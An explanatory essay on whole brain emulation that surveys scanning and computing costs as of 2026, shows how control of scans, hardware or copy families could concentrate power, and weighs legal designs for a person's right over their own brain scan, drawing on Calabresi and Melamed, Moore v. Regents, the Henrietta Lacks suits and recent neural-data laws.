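# Individual rights over one's own brain scan as a check on concentrated control

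## Brain emulation and why control of scans could concentrate power

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as a computer program. Technicians would scan the structure of the person's brain in enough detail to rebuild its workings in software, which would then behave as that person would. No one has done this for a human being, but economists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1990s, partly because it might change how power is distributed. Whoever held the scan of a capable brain could make any number of workers, officials or soldiers from it.

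One proposed check on concentrated control is a scan right, which is each person's legal power to decide who may store, copy, run, alter or delete their brain scan and its copies. A scan is a stored record of one person's brain, detailed enough to run as software. An emulation is a running program made from a scan, and the source person is the human whose brain was scanned. A copy is any one emulation, running or in storage, made from a scan or from another copy. All the copies that descend from one source person form a copy family, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a clan.

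### What an emulation would take

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the latest full survey of the field, defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. An employer or a general would care about the difference, because a simulation is likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training data.

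A person could build a brain emulation without understanding how thought works. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the job to moving a program onto a new kind of machine. A programmer can do that without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in.

Anyone trying to emulate a brain would need a scan that captures which neurons connect to which, and probably a good deal of the chemistry at the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. They would also need rules for how each brain cell's state changes when its neighbours signal to it, and a computer large enough to hold the state of every synapse and apply those rules thousands of times a second.

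The cell model may prove the hardest of these. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distinguishes the fast signalling between neurons, which biophysicists can already describe with equations, from the slow changes by which a brain learns. Most demonstrations so far leave out the slow changes. A model without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory or learn a task, so it would be of little use as a worker. If the rules for the slow changes were slightly wrong, the emulation would be recognisably the same person but with altered learning, mood and personality, which the essay compares to the effects of long-term drug exposure.

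### How far the science had got by late 2026

No one has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The largest complete wiring map of a brain, or connectome, is of a male fruit fly's. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which co-led the work, reported in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) that the map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reviewers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

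According to the same survey, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a far lower figure of around $4 billion for the imaging. It assumes that engineers will combine fast microscopes with a tissue treatment that so far works only on slow ones, and that AI will take over the checking. Nobody has tested either assumption at the scale of a whole brain, so the eventual price of a scan is largely unknown.

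Emulating a brain also takes much more than a wiring map. The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a complete map of them for nearly four decades, but they still have no faithful emulation of the worm.

That history explains the reception of a claim made in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon described a model of over 125,000 neurons driving a simulated body, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's later write-up showed that its team had joined existing models of the fly's brain and body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that those details strengthened neuroscientists' objections and that some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted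 to brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Without such tests, a buyer, court or regulator would have trouble telling a working scan from one that merely looks good in a video.

Larger projects are under way, but they have different aims. Scientists in a Stanford initiative plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model trained on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the model is useful and feasible. A model trained to match recordings is probably closer to a simulation in the survey's sense, so even if the project fully succeeds, it might not produce a scan that anyone could put to work.

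The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* judges human emulation "likely a few decades away". Past projects suggest this may be optimistic. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union later put roughly €1 billion into the related Human Brain Project. According to a lay guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected. AI could shorten the wait by taking over most of the analysis. Even then, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AI matches human researchers, because tissue chemistry, cell experiments and trial runs on mice take time however intelligent the AI is.

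Scanning a brain at the level of synapses destroys it, because technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces. According to the essay, there is no plausible way around this, since methods that leave a living brain intact are orders of magnitude too coarse. The source person would therefore be biologically dead before the first copy ran, and the right over the scan would have to pass immediately to somebody else, perhaps a copy or an heir.

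### From one scan to a workforce

In 1994, Hanson described the properties of emulations that make them relevant to power. They are easy to copy, because a machine can read out one emulation's state and write it to new hardware. The two minds start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy also keeps the original's skills, so a copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law immediately, without the two decades of upbringing and further professional training that a human needs. Emulations also run faster on faster computers, so one could live through several years of work in a calendar year.

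Suppose that one engineer, with twenty years of education and practice behind her, agrees to a scan, and that somebody runs a million copies at ten times human speed. In one calendar year they do

1,000,000 copies × 10 years of work each = 10,000,000 person-years of skilled work.

Training a million human engineers to her level would have taken twenty million person-years, while a million copies of her required only her own twenty years of training. Anyone who wants work on that scale ordinarily needs the cooperation of millions of people, any of whom can quit, strike or talk to a journalist, but in this example only one person had to agree.

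Running a million copies of an emulation would take hardware that does not exist. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI data-centre chip, and cost about $40,000 an hour. A million copies would need 20 billion of these chips, 200 times the stock the essay projects for the end of 2027. That stock could run about 5,000 copies.

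Emulations could also run at only about five times human speed, by the essay's estimate. The model must update every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At ten times human speed, that leaves ten microseconds per step, and the calculations alone would take about eleven. Hanson imagined emulations running 260 times faster than people, but he assumed that a brain needs about 10^15 operations per second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., web edition) puts the figure at about 10^19.

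These numbers are for the first emulations, which would copy biology closely. The essay also cites an estimate that a computer could match the brain's cognitive work with about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed emulation needs. If engineers achieved that full reduction in both memory and processing, a copy would need about 20 chips and cost about $40 an hour, well below the $200 an hour that the essay assumes for a senior knowledge worker. A million copies would fit on half the chips the essay projects for the end of 2026. Nobody knows whether such compression would preserve the person, and the essay expresses doubt that it would preserve behaviour over months or years.

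So the million-copy workforce depends on a large fall in the cost of running a mind. Until then, computers are the scarce input, and their owners have most of the leverage. Once the cost falls, a good scan could be worth more than the data center that runs it.

### Three places where control could gather

Concentrated control means that one actor or a few can decide what most emulated labour does without others' agreement. The definition concerns decisions rather than wealth, so control would not be concentrated in a society where a few people grew rich from licensing their scans but thousands of independent firms directed the copies. A government that could give most copies their orders would have concentrated control even if it owned no scans.

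An actor could reach that state by holding scans. The holder can start new copies whenever hardware is available, and can delete a disobedient copy and restart from the stored version. But a scan is a file, so it can leak. The essay estimates that a finished human scan would contain a few petabytes of information (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which is large but well within what a data centre can copy. Hanson warned that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves.

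Controlling the hardware gives a different kind of power from controlling the scans. Whoever runs the machines can pause, slow or erase the copies on them, and can mistreat those copies unseen. Hanson pointed out that torturing an emulation need not leave any direct physical evidence. Hardware is harder to steal or hide than a file, at least while running one mind takes a small data centre. But the hardware's owner needs a scan before there is any emulated labour to direct.

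The remaining route is to command a large copy family, which doesn't require owning the scan or the servers. A million copies of one person start with the same loyalties and habits of thought, and if they trust one leader, whether the source person, a particular copy or an outsider, that leader may be able to direct them. It is uncertain how united a family would stay. Hanson expected some families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and that large families would find obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures. A large family may not be necessary to gain power. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a single emulated person who becomes very powerful by thinking fast and modifying their own mind.

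When different actors control the scans, the hardware and the copies' allegiance, each can withhold something the others need, but if one actor controls all three, nobody within the arrangement can do so. A legal right for each source person might keep control divided. That right would apply directly to scans and copies, but would affect who owns the hardware or where a family of copies places its loyalty only indirectly.

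### If capable AI comes first

Hanson's economics, including his forecast of falling wages, assumes that emulations arrive before machines that can do most human work. Developments up to 2026 suggest the opposite order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. If AI does come first, few buyers will want scans for general labour, and a ruler who wants obedient workers can use AI instead. The remaining demand for scans would come from uses that need a human, or one particular human, for their identity, values or judgement. A scan right would then govern a smaller and more unusual market than the one Hanson described, and it would not limit power built from AI.

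### The positions and the points in dispute

Some argue that personal control over brain scans would spread power, because anyone who wanted a workforce of emulations would have to bargain with many separate people. Others argue that rights over scans work only if their owners can trade them and choose among competing firms or agencies to protect them. A third group argues that individual consent cannot check power at all, however well the law protects it.

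They disagree on five points. The most basic is whether one willing source person is enough to supply everything a would-be ruler needs. The second is how far poverty or threats would push people to sell. The third is the advance waiver, an agreement made before scanning or copying that gives up rights the source person or later copies would otherwise have. The fourth is whether a right that holds in only some places might be defeated by jurisdiction shopping, which means moving data, hardware or contracts to the country with the most favorable law. The fifth is enforcement, since the enforcers may not be emulations themselves and would have to police minds that could outnumber them and think faster than they do.

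## What a right over one's own scan could contain

A scan right is a bundle of powers, and a legislature could grant only some of them. The engineer in the earlier example might be able to refuse the scan but have no say over later copying, or she might get a share of the income but be unable to stop the work. So anyone who proposes the right as a check on concentrated control has to specify which powers she would hold and whether she could sell them. They also have to decide what happens to those powers once a copy of her is running, because the copy may be a person who objects to being owned.

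### The parts of the right

The first power is to refuse scanning, and it is the only one that does not depend on controlling a file. Once the scan exists, other people will probably hold it, and the scanned person's remaining powers work only if those people follow her instructions or someone forces them to.

A power over storage lets the source person decide who keeps the file, and a power over copying lets her decide whether they may duplicate it. Neither necessarily limits how often somebody runs it. An archive could keep ten backups and never start one, while an employer with a single stored file could start it ten thousand times every morning and delete the results at night. A licence permits others to make or run copies on stated terms, while the source person keeps the right. To limit a workforce, a licence would have to cap the number of running minds as well as the number of stored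 files.

Alteration covers any edit to the stored scan or to a running copy. Someone planning a coup could edit a copy of an official who would refuse an unlawful order, and the edited copy might obey. The philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, that governments could use such edits to instil loyalty. As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved state of the mind observe an edit's effects and then approve or veto the edit.

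A right over deletion contains two conflicting powers, one to have a file erased and one to stop others from erasing it. The engineer might want every trace of a leaked scan destroyed, but a copy of her that had been running for ten years would want protection from that order.

The right to income can exist without any control over how a scan is used. Under American copyright law, once a songwriter has allowed a recording of a song to be sold, other musicians may record their own versions without asking, as long as they pay a set royalty. Lawmakers could treat scans the same way, and some source people would become rich without being able to refuse anyone permission to use their scans.

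Revocation, the power to withdraw permission already given, would help most against a licensee who behaves well until the copies are in place. Firms would resist it, since a company with ten thousand copies at work could lose its staff overnight. It is also the hardest part of the right to apply, because when the engineer revokes a licence, somebody has to decide whether the running copies stop. Stopping them might amount to killing people, but letting them continue would leave the licensee with its workforce.

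### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Lawmakers would also have to settle how other people could obtain these powers from her. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out the standard scheme, which separates two decisions that any legal system makes. The state first decides who holds an entitlement, meaning whose side it will take when interests conflict. It then chooses among the three kinds of protection named in the paper's title.

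Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The engineer could name any price for a licence or turn down every offer.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay an amount set by a court or agency, which may be less than the holder would have demanded. A ministry could run the engineer's scan against her wishes if it paid her that amount.

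Under inalienability, the state forbids the transfer even when buyer and seller both want it. The engineer could keep her scan or have it erased, but she could not sell it.

Calabresi and Melamed explain the appeal of liability rules with an imaginary tract of land, Guidacres, divided into 1,000 parcels with one owner each. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would each pay $100 to have a park there, or $10 million in total. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to capture some of the $2 million surplus, the total price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, the state sets the price, so owners can't hold out.

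A firm looking for an engineer seldom has this problem, because it can approach a different engineer. The efficiency argument for a liability rule is therefore weak for most scans, and the price would be close to arbitrary. Suppose that a heavily compressed copy costs $40 an hour to run and does work worth $200 an hour, as in the earlier estimates. The margin on one copy working 2,000 hours a year would be

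($200 − $40) × 2,000 hours = $320,000.

A million copies of the engineer would earn $320 billion a year if they did not push wages down, which they surely would. An agency setting the payment could defend giving the engineer either one ordinary salary or a share of a sum hundreds of thousands of times larger. Calabresi and Melamed concede that governments misjudge the price even of land, since no assessor can measure an owner's possible sentimental attachment to it.

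A liability rule also removes her veto, which is the more serious problem for a check on power, because a government that can raise taxes can pay the price. A property rule has the same weakness in practice if the only penalty for running a scan without permission is a fine the offender can easily afford.

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale outright, and the one most relevant to concentrated control is harm to third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer. They could pay the owner not to sell, but there are many of them, and each would rather let the others pay. The sale of a scan to a would-be ruler could work the same way. The engineer and the buyer both gain, but the sale harms millions of people who cannot organise to outbid the buyer.

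Other reasons for a ban on sales concern the seller. People may want to prevent themselves from making a sale they expect to regret, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to resist temptation. Lawmakers may also think they know what is good for the seller better than the seller does. Calabresi and Melamed warn, however, that any ban on sales redistributes wealth. A ban on selling babies, for example, makes people who could cheaply produce them poorer. People with sought-after skills or little else to sell would lose the most from a ban on selling scans.

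Lawmakers can also combine the rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule applies when the government takes it for public use, and inalienability applies when the owner is too drunk to agree to a sale. Similarly, the law could let the engineer license copies at any price but not let her sign away her power to revoke.

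### When the copy may be a person

All of this assumes the state knows who holds the entitlement. Unlike land, a scan might acquire a claim to itself as soon as somebody runs it.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They propose two principles for avoiding unfair discrimination against such minds. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, such as cells or silicon. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

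A copy differs from its source person in origin and material, so the case for its equality needs both principles. A duplicate of the engineer made from living cells, with the same thoughts and experiences, would differ from her only in origin and so would have equal status. If the duplicate were made in silicon instead, only the material would change, so it would have equal status too. If it would be wrong to own the engineer, it would seem wrong to own her emulation.

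People who doubt that emulations would be conscious will reject the starting assumption. Bostrom and Shulman also note possible exceptions to the substrate principle. On some theories, relationships can raise a being's status, so a baby or a pet may count for more than its own capacities would justify. On another theory, status depends partly on how easily a being could have turned out differently, so a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. In both cases, the exception raises the status of a being with lesser capacities, so it gives little support for treating a fully capable copy as property.

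The step from moral status to legal rights is less secure. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a state may have strong practical reasons to treat beings of equal moral status differently. They give the example of copies made by illegal mass replication, whose political power the state might limit to discourage such schemes. So a copy could have a full claim against being owned and still have no right to multiply.

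Neither principle gives much protection to a stored scan that nobody has ever run, because it has had no experiences of its own. Erasing it might wrong nobody except the source person. Erasing a paused copy might be a killing, because the copy has already lived for some time and, once restarted, would pick up where it left off, like a patient waking from anaesthetic.

### Who should hold the right after copying

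The law could give the source person ownership of every copy. This design gives her the strongest veto, because she could withhold the whole workforce with a single refusal or recall it later by revoking her permission. But if the copies are people, it also makes her the owner of a million other people, who would have no legal defence if she had them edited or erased. If she chose to command them herself, the law would have created the concentration of control it was meant to prevent.

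In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the television comedy *Upload* to explore what ownership of minds could look like. In the show, a company called Horizen scans dying customers and runs their minds in a virtual world. The uploads have no legal personhood, so they cannot own property, make contracts or go to court. Horizen owns the prose they write and even their golf shots. Marinotti and Lubin see the beginnings of this in existing copyright law. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and in 2020 a Chinese court gave the technology company Tencent the rights to stories its AI had produced.

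In the show, uploads cannot sue if Horizen breaks its own terms. The hero's girlfriend pays for his account, so she decides what he eats and wears. Living account holders can also have uploads frozen or deleted. Ownership has therefore passed from the source person to whoever pays the bill. Activists campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded but neglect the rights of people already uploaded. Lawmakers could make a similar mistake if they wrote a scan right entirely around the consent of the living.

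Source ownership has a further difficulty because the source person does not survive the scan. Suppose technicians then start two copies of the engineer in the same second. Both remember signing the papers, and both expect to be in charge. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can count as the survival of the person emulated, but that gives no reason to choose one copy over the other. A court would have to choose arbitrarily, perhaps by serial number, and one copy would then own the other.

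Self-ownership avoids this by giving each copy control of itself from the moment it starts. The source person can still refuse to be scanned, and she or someone acting for her can forbid anyone to run the scan for as long as either holds that power. Once a copy exists, she cannot recall it or take its wages, and it can leave a job she chose for it if it dislikes the work.

If copies own themselves, much of the check on power moves from the source person to the copies. A ruler would need their continuing cooperation, as an employer of humans does today, although copies that begin with identical loyalties might well all stay or all leave. Self-ownership also increases the number of possible sellers, because each copy carries nearly everything of value in the original scan. If every copy may license further copies of itself, a buyer refused by 999 copies can still ask the thousandth. Bostrom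 and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict an individual AI's ability to sell valuable intellectual property that it embodies, in order to preserve the incentive to invest in training AIs. The same restriction could also protect copies that refuse to sell from one that is willing.

That is one argument for joint rights, under which the copy family decides together. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to the stages of a human life. Courts hold a woman of fifty responsible for what she did at forty, and two copies that separated an hour ago may resemble each other more closely than she resembles her younger self. They infer that related copies may share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. A family could hold the stored scan in common and divide the income from new copies.

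The members would still need a way to settle disagreements. If each copy has a veto, the Guidacres problem recurs within the family, since one holdout among a thousand can block a licence that all the others want. If the majority decides, members can win votes by copying themselves. If 600 copies oppose a licence to a ministry and 400 support it, the supporters need to start only 201 more copies of themselves to win by 601 to 600. Officials could refuse to count copies made without permission, but they would need a reliable record of which copies had it.

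Lawmakers could divide the rights over a scan among different holders. If a running copy is a person, it has the best claim to decide whether it works, whether anyone edits it and whether it continues to exist. Storing the scan and making new copies affect the living person and all the copies, which is a reason for them to make those decisions jointly. The living person would keep the choice of whether to be scanned at all. This division is probably the easiest to defend morally, but it weakens the check on concentrated control. Revocation could prevent new copies, but those already working for a ruler would stop only if they chose to.

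### Cells taken from a body and multiplied

No court has yet heard a case about a scan of this kind. The nearest precedents concern cells that researchers took from a patient and grew in large quantities.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his physician at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had arranged to keep part of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Moore travelled from Seattle for follow-up visits until 1983, and Golde took more blood and tissue each time. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line, cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

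The judges allowed Moore to sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests. They did not let him sue for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. Moore therefore had a right to an informed choice before the operation but no property claim to the cell line that came from it. Applied to a scan, the ruling would support the source person's power to refuse but give them almost no rights after that.

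Some of the court's reasoning would favour a scanning company. The judges called the patented cell line "factually and legally distinct" from Moore's own cells, because growing human cells in culture is difficult and patent law rewards the effort. A company that had sliced, imaged and reconstructed an entire brain could make the same argument more strongly. Moore had also compared his cells to a name or face, in which earlier courts had recognised a proprietary interest. The judges rejected the comparison because the valuable substances his cells produced have the same structure in everyone. That objection would be weaker against the source person of a scan, because a scan is valuable largely for what is particular to that person.

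The judges also worried about innocent users. Conversion is a strict-liability wrong, so any laboratory that received the cells could be liable even if it knew nothing about Moore. The judges declined to make scientists check the consent behind every sample and said the legislature should decide whether to impose such a duty. To limit a ruler, a scan right would need a similar duty, since the ruler might well obtain the scan through intermediaries. Anyone running a copy would have to show a chain of permission leading back to the source person.

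The family of Henrietta Lacks has won money without such a ruling. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumour in 1951 without her knowledge. The cells became HeLa, the first human cell line that could grow indefinitely, and companies have profited from it for decades. Her descendants sued the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021 and settled in 2023 (WBUR, 2023). In early 2026 the drug maker Novartis settled a similar suit, in which the estate had asked for all of the company's net profits from the cell line (Witte, 2026, *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*). The terms of both settlements are secret, and suits against two other companies were still active in March 2026.

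Lawyers for Henrietta Lacks's estate argued that Thermo Fisher had unjustly enriched itself by profiting from her cells long after their origin was widely known. That argument supports a right to income, but the case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent, so it remains unclear whether a court would accept it. The first payment also came more than seventy years after doctors took the cells. A right meant to check power would have to work within the days or weeks when someone was starting copies of a scanned person.

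### Neural data and neurorights

Lawmakers have also begun to protect information from the brain, mainly with headsets and implants in mind. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for recording brain signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought the case because he objected to how Emotiv stored and used his recordings. The court found that Emotiv needed his express consent to use the data for research. It ordered the company to erase his data and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. The ruling covers storage and deletion and comes close to a power of revocation, though Girardi's recordings could not be run as an emulation.

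American states that protect neural data have mostly done so by extending consumer privacy law, according to *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing note from the Neurorights Foundation. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) counts Vermont as the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive, after California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Delaware followed in September 2026. California's law lets people limit a business to what it reasonably needs for the service they requested, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). Montana requires express consent for collection, disclosure and research use, and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) judged its rules the most extensive of the four state laws then in place.

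These statutes deal with storage and disclosure, but some of them might not apply to a scan. California and Montana define neural data as information produced by measuring nervous system activity. A scan for emulation would record the structure of a dead brain, which has no activity to measure. So the law might protect an hour of headset recordings but not a scan detailed enough to emulate the whole mind. Consumer privacy laws also generally protect only living customers, and the person scanned would be dead.

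Delaware's House Bill 380 goes further towards inalienability. From 1 January 2027, consent alone will not make a sale of sensitive data lawful in the state. According to WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026), the disclosure must also be strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, calling a categorical ban "a step too far". Even Delaware's rule might not restrict trade in scans much. If the engineer asked an agency to find employers for her copies, the agency could argue that sending the scan to employers was strictly necessary for the service.

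The Vermont Legislature's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026), which the governor approved in May 2026, also adopts a statement of neurological rights, including neural data privacy and freedom of thought. A law firm's summary, DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, also lists protection from unauthorised neurotechnological interventions. This protection comes closest to a power over alteration, but a court would have to decide whether an emulation counts as an individual. Vermont's separate consumer privacy law takes effect only in 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. A citizen would then depend on a state official to act, even if the state itself were misusing the data.

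The broadest text is a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states. Such information could plausibly include a structural scan. The recommendation covers devices from design to disposal, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy.

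These rules cover almost nothing about running a mind. Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect neural data, not to regulate any algorithm or AI that might use it. Some states also regulate contracts for digital replicas, but those statutes concern a performer's voice or likeness. A company that had lawfully obtained the engineer's scan could run a million copies, and the neural data laws would neither cap the number nor give any copy clear standing to object.

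## The case that personal control would spread power

Supporters of a scan right argue that it would limit the size of an emulated workforce, though legislators did not write the neural data laws for that purpose. Most parts of this argument come from people with other concerns, such as the safety of the emulations themselves.

### From a right to refuse to a bargain

The argument is that skill is now spread across about eight billion people, most of whom have trained their minds to do something useful. No one has ever owned all the world's skilled minds the way one can own a chip factory or an oil field. Even slave owners needed living people to do the work, and those people could work badly, run away or rebel. Scanning would weaken this protection against concentrated control, since whoever held the file could have the skill without the person. Giving people rights over their own scans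 would restore some of that protection.

Without individual rights over brain scans, a government or company could gain control of thousands of minds through a single decision. A government could order hospitals to scan everyone who died in them, or a company could buy an archive of preserved brains. If each source person can refuse, the same government needs thousands of separate agreements. This requires a property rule, because a liability rule would let the government pay a set price for the scans without their consent.

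Suppose that a ministry wants a million copies, and that source people generally refuse to license more than 100 copies each. The ministry then needs

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 licences.

Each of those 10,000 people can set conditions. One might rule out police and military work, and another might require an end date or the copies' freedom to resign. If the ministry orders its copies to break up a protest and 3,000 source people withdraw, the ministry can no longer start new copies from their scans. The 300,000 copies already at work might also leave, since they share the outlook of the people who objected.

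So much bargaining would also make a plot hard to hide. If each person the ministry approaches has one chance in a thousand of telling a journalist, and they decide independently, the chance that all 10,000 stay silent is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. With a single source person, the chance of silence would be 99.9%. The ministry could improve its odds by lying about what the copies were for, but the lie would have to survive 10,000 conversations and whatever inspections the licences allowed.

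A workforce copied from the brain scans of 10,000 people would also be harder for one leader to command than a workforce copied from one person, unless the ministry had chosen the 10,000 for their obedience.

### The computer as a body

The nearest published proposal is in neuroscientist Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), though he aimed to protect emulations from abuse rather than to limit rulers. Anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without detection, and the emulation might have no control over the machine it needs to survive. Sandberg had raised similar worries at a conference in New York. Gizmodo reported in *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* that he also discussed bootlegged minds and the ownership of brain scans there.

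Sandberg proposed strict privacy for emulations, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because that hardware is "in a sense their physical bodies". He thought encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

Privacy would protect an emulation more than it protects a human. Reading an emulation's complete state is enough to copy it, whereas a doctor who reads a patient's entire file still can't copy the patient. A rule against reading an emulation's complete state would therefore also prohibit copying it.

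If each emulation owned the hardware it ran on, hosts would lose the power to pause, slow or erase it. Each of a million copies employed by a ministry could then refuse an order without risking being switched off. The first emulations could not afford their own hardware, because each would need about 20,000 AI chips, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Even a heavily compressed copy could buy its machine only if it earned well above its running costs, and Hanson expects competition among copies to push wages down.

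Most copies would probably run on machines owned by someone else, so they would depend on Sandberg's alternative, legal protection. The host would own the machine but could not legally switch it off, open it or read its memory while a copy was running on it.

Encrypted simulation would run the emulation in a form that the machine's operator cannot read, so an operator who copied the data could not inspect or usefully edit it. Known methods of computing on encrypted data are far slower than ordinary computing, a serious drawback for a program that already needs thousands of chips. Tamper-resistant hardware might instead keep the decryption keys in a sealed chip that destroys them if anyone opens it. With either technique, the operator could still stop the emulation by cutting the power.

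A host could also silence a difficult copy without erasing it, by leaving it paused. BioEdge's account of Sandberg's paper raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Without that right, a copy could refuse orders only while the host kept it running.

The Gizmodo article's writer had proposed a list of rights for emulations in 2010. It included the rights not to be shut down, to keep others from altering one's code, and to decide whether to copy oneself. The last is close to a right over one's own scan, but held by the copy. The writer also saw a need for rules to stop people from enslaving their own copies, a danger that grows if source people own every copy made from them.

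All of these protections need enforcers, and Chomanski (2022) objects in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the enforcers would be no more trustworthy than the people they restrained.

### If attackers can steal computing time

An attacker might violate a scan right or a hardware right from another continent, over a network. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much of the risk from emulation depends on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights over their computers' processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal.

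Processing time matters because it limits how many copies anyone can run. When owners can protect their machines, someone with a good scan has to buy or rent hardware for each additional copy, and the suppliers can refuse, raise the price or ask what the hardware is for. A thief could take over hardware without anyone's agreement, using malware to erase the emulations on a computer without damaging it and then filling it with copies of their own.

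If those copies are good at breaking into computers, each theft makes the next one easier. Suppose that 1,000 of them capture enough hardware every week to increase their number by 10%. After a year there would be

1,000 × 1.1^52 ≈ 142,000 copies,

and the thief would not have signed a single contract for the hardware. The 10% is only an illustration, but any steady percentage produces the same pattern until the attackers run short of machines to take.

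One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". Governments that believed they lived in such a world would have a reason to strike first, because a rival's computers would be both a threat and a prize. They might also mistake a rival's defences for preparations to attack. For supporters of scan rights, this implies that a veto over scans needs secure computers to work. Otherwise a would-be ruler could license one scan honestly and steal the hardware to run a million copies, or steal the scan as well.

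Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that emulation may be safer if technicians scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more scenario-dependent. Their reasoning is probably that a larger first population is harder to monopolize. If scanning is the last obstacle, the first successful scan could give its holder the only human emulation in the world. If scanning comes earlier, scans accumulate while researchers work out the rules by which brain cells change, and thousands of people's scans might then become usable at about the same time.

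Scanning more people would not spread power if one archive held all the scans, since the archive could run them all on its own authority. A larger scanned population helps most when there is something like a scan right, which gives each person scanned, or whoever inherits the right, a say in whether the scan is ever run.

The same paper concludes, with more confidence, that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Running a million copies would take 200 times the stock of AI chips projected for the end of 2027. If that stock doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight years to grow that large, which would give courts and legislatures time to adapt. A breakthrough in compression could remove most of that delay at once. Emulation also now seems likely to arrive after capable AI, when there would be many more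 processors, so a gradual start is less likely than it looked in 2014.

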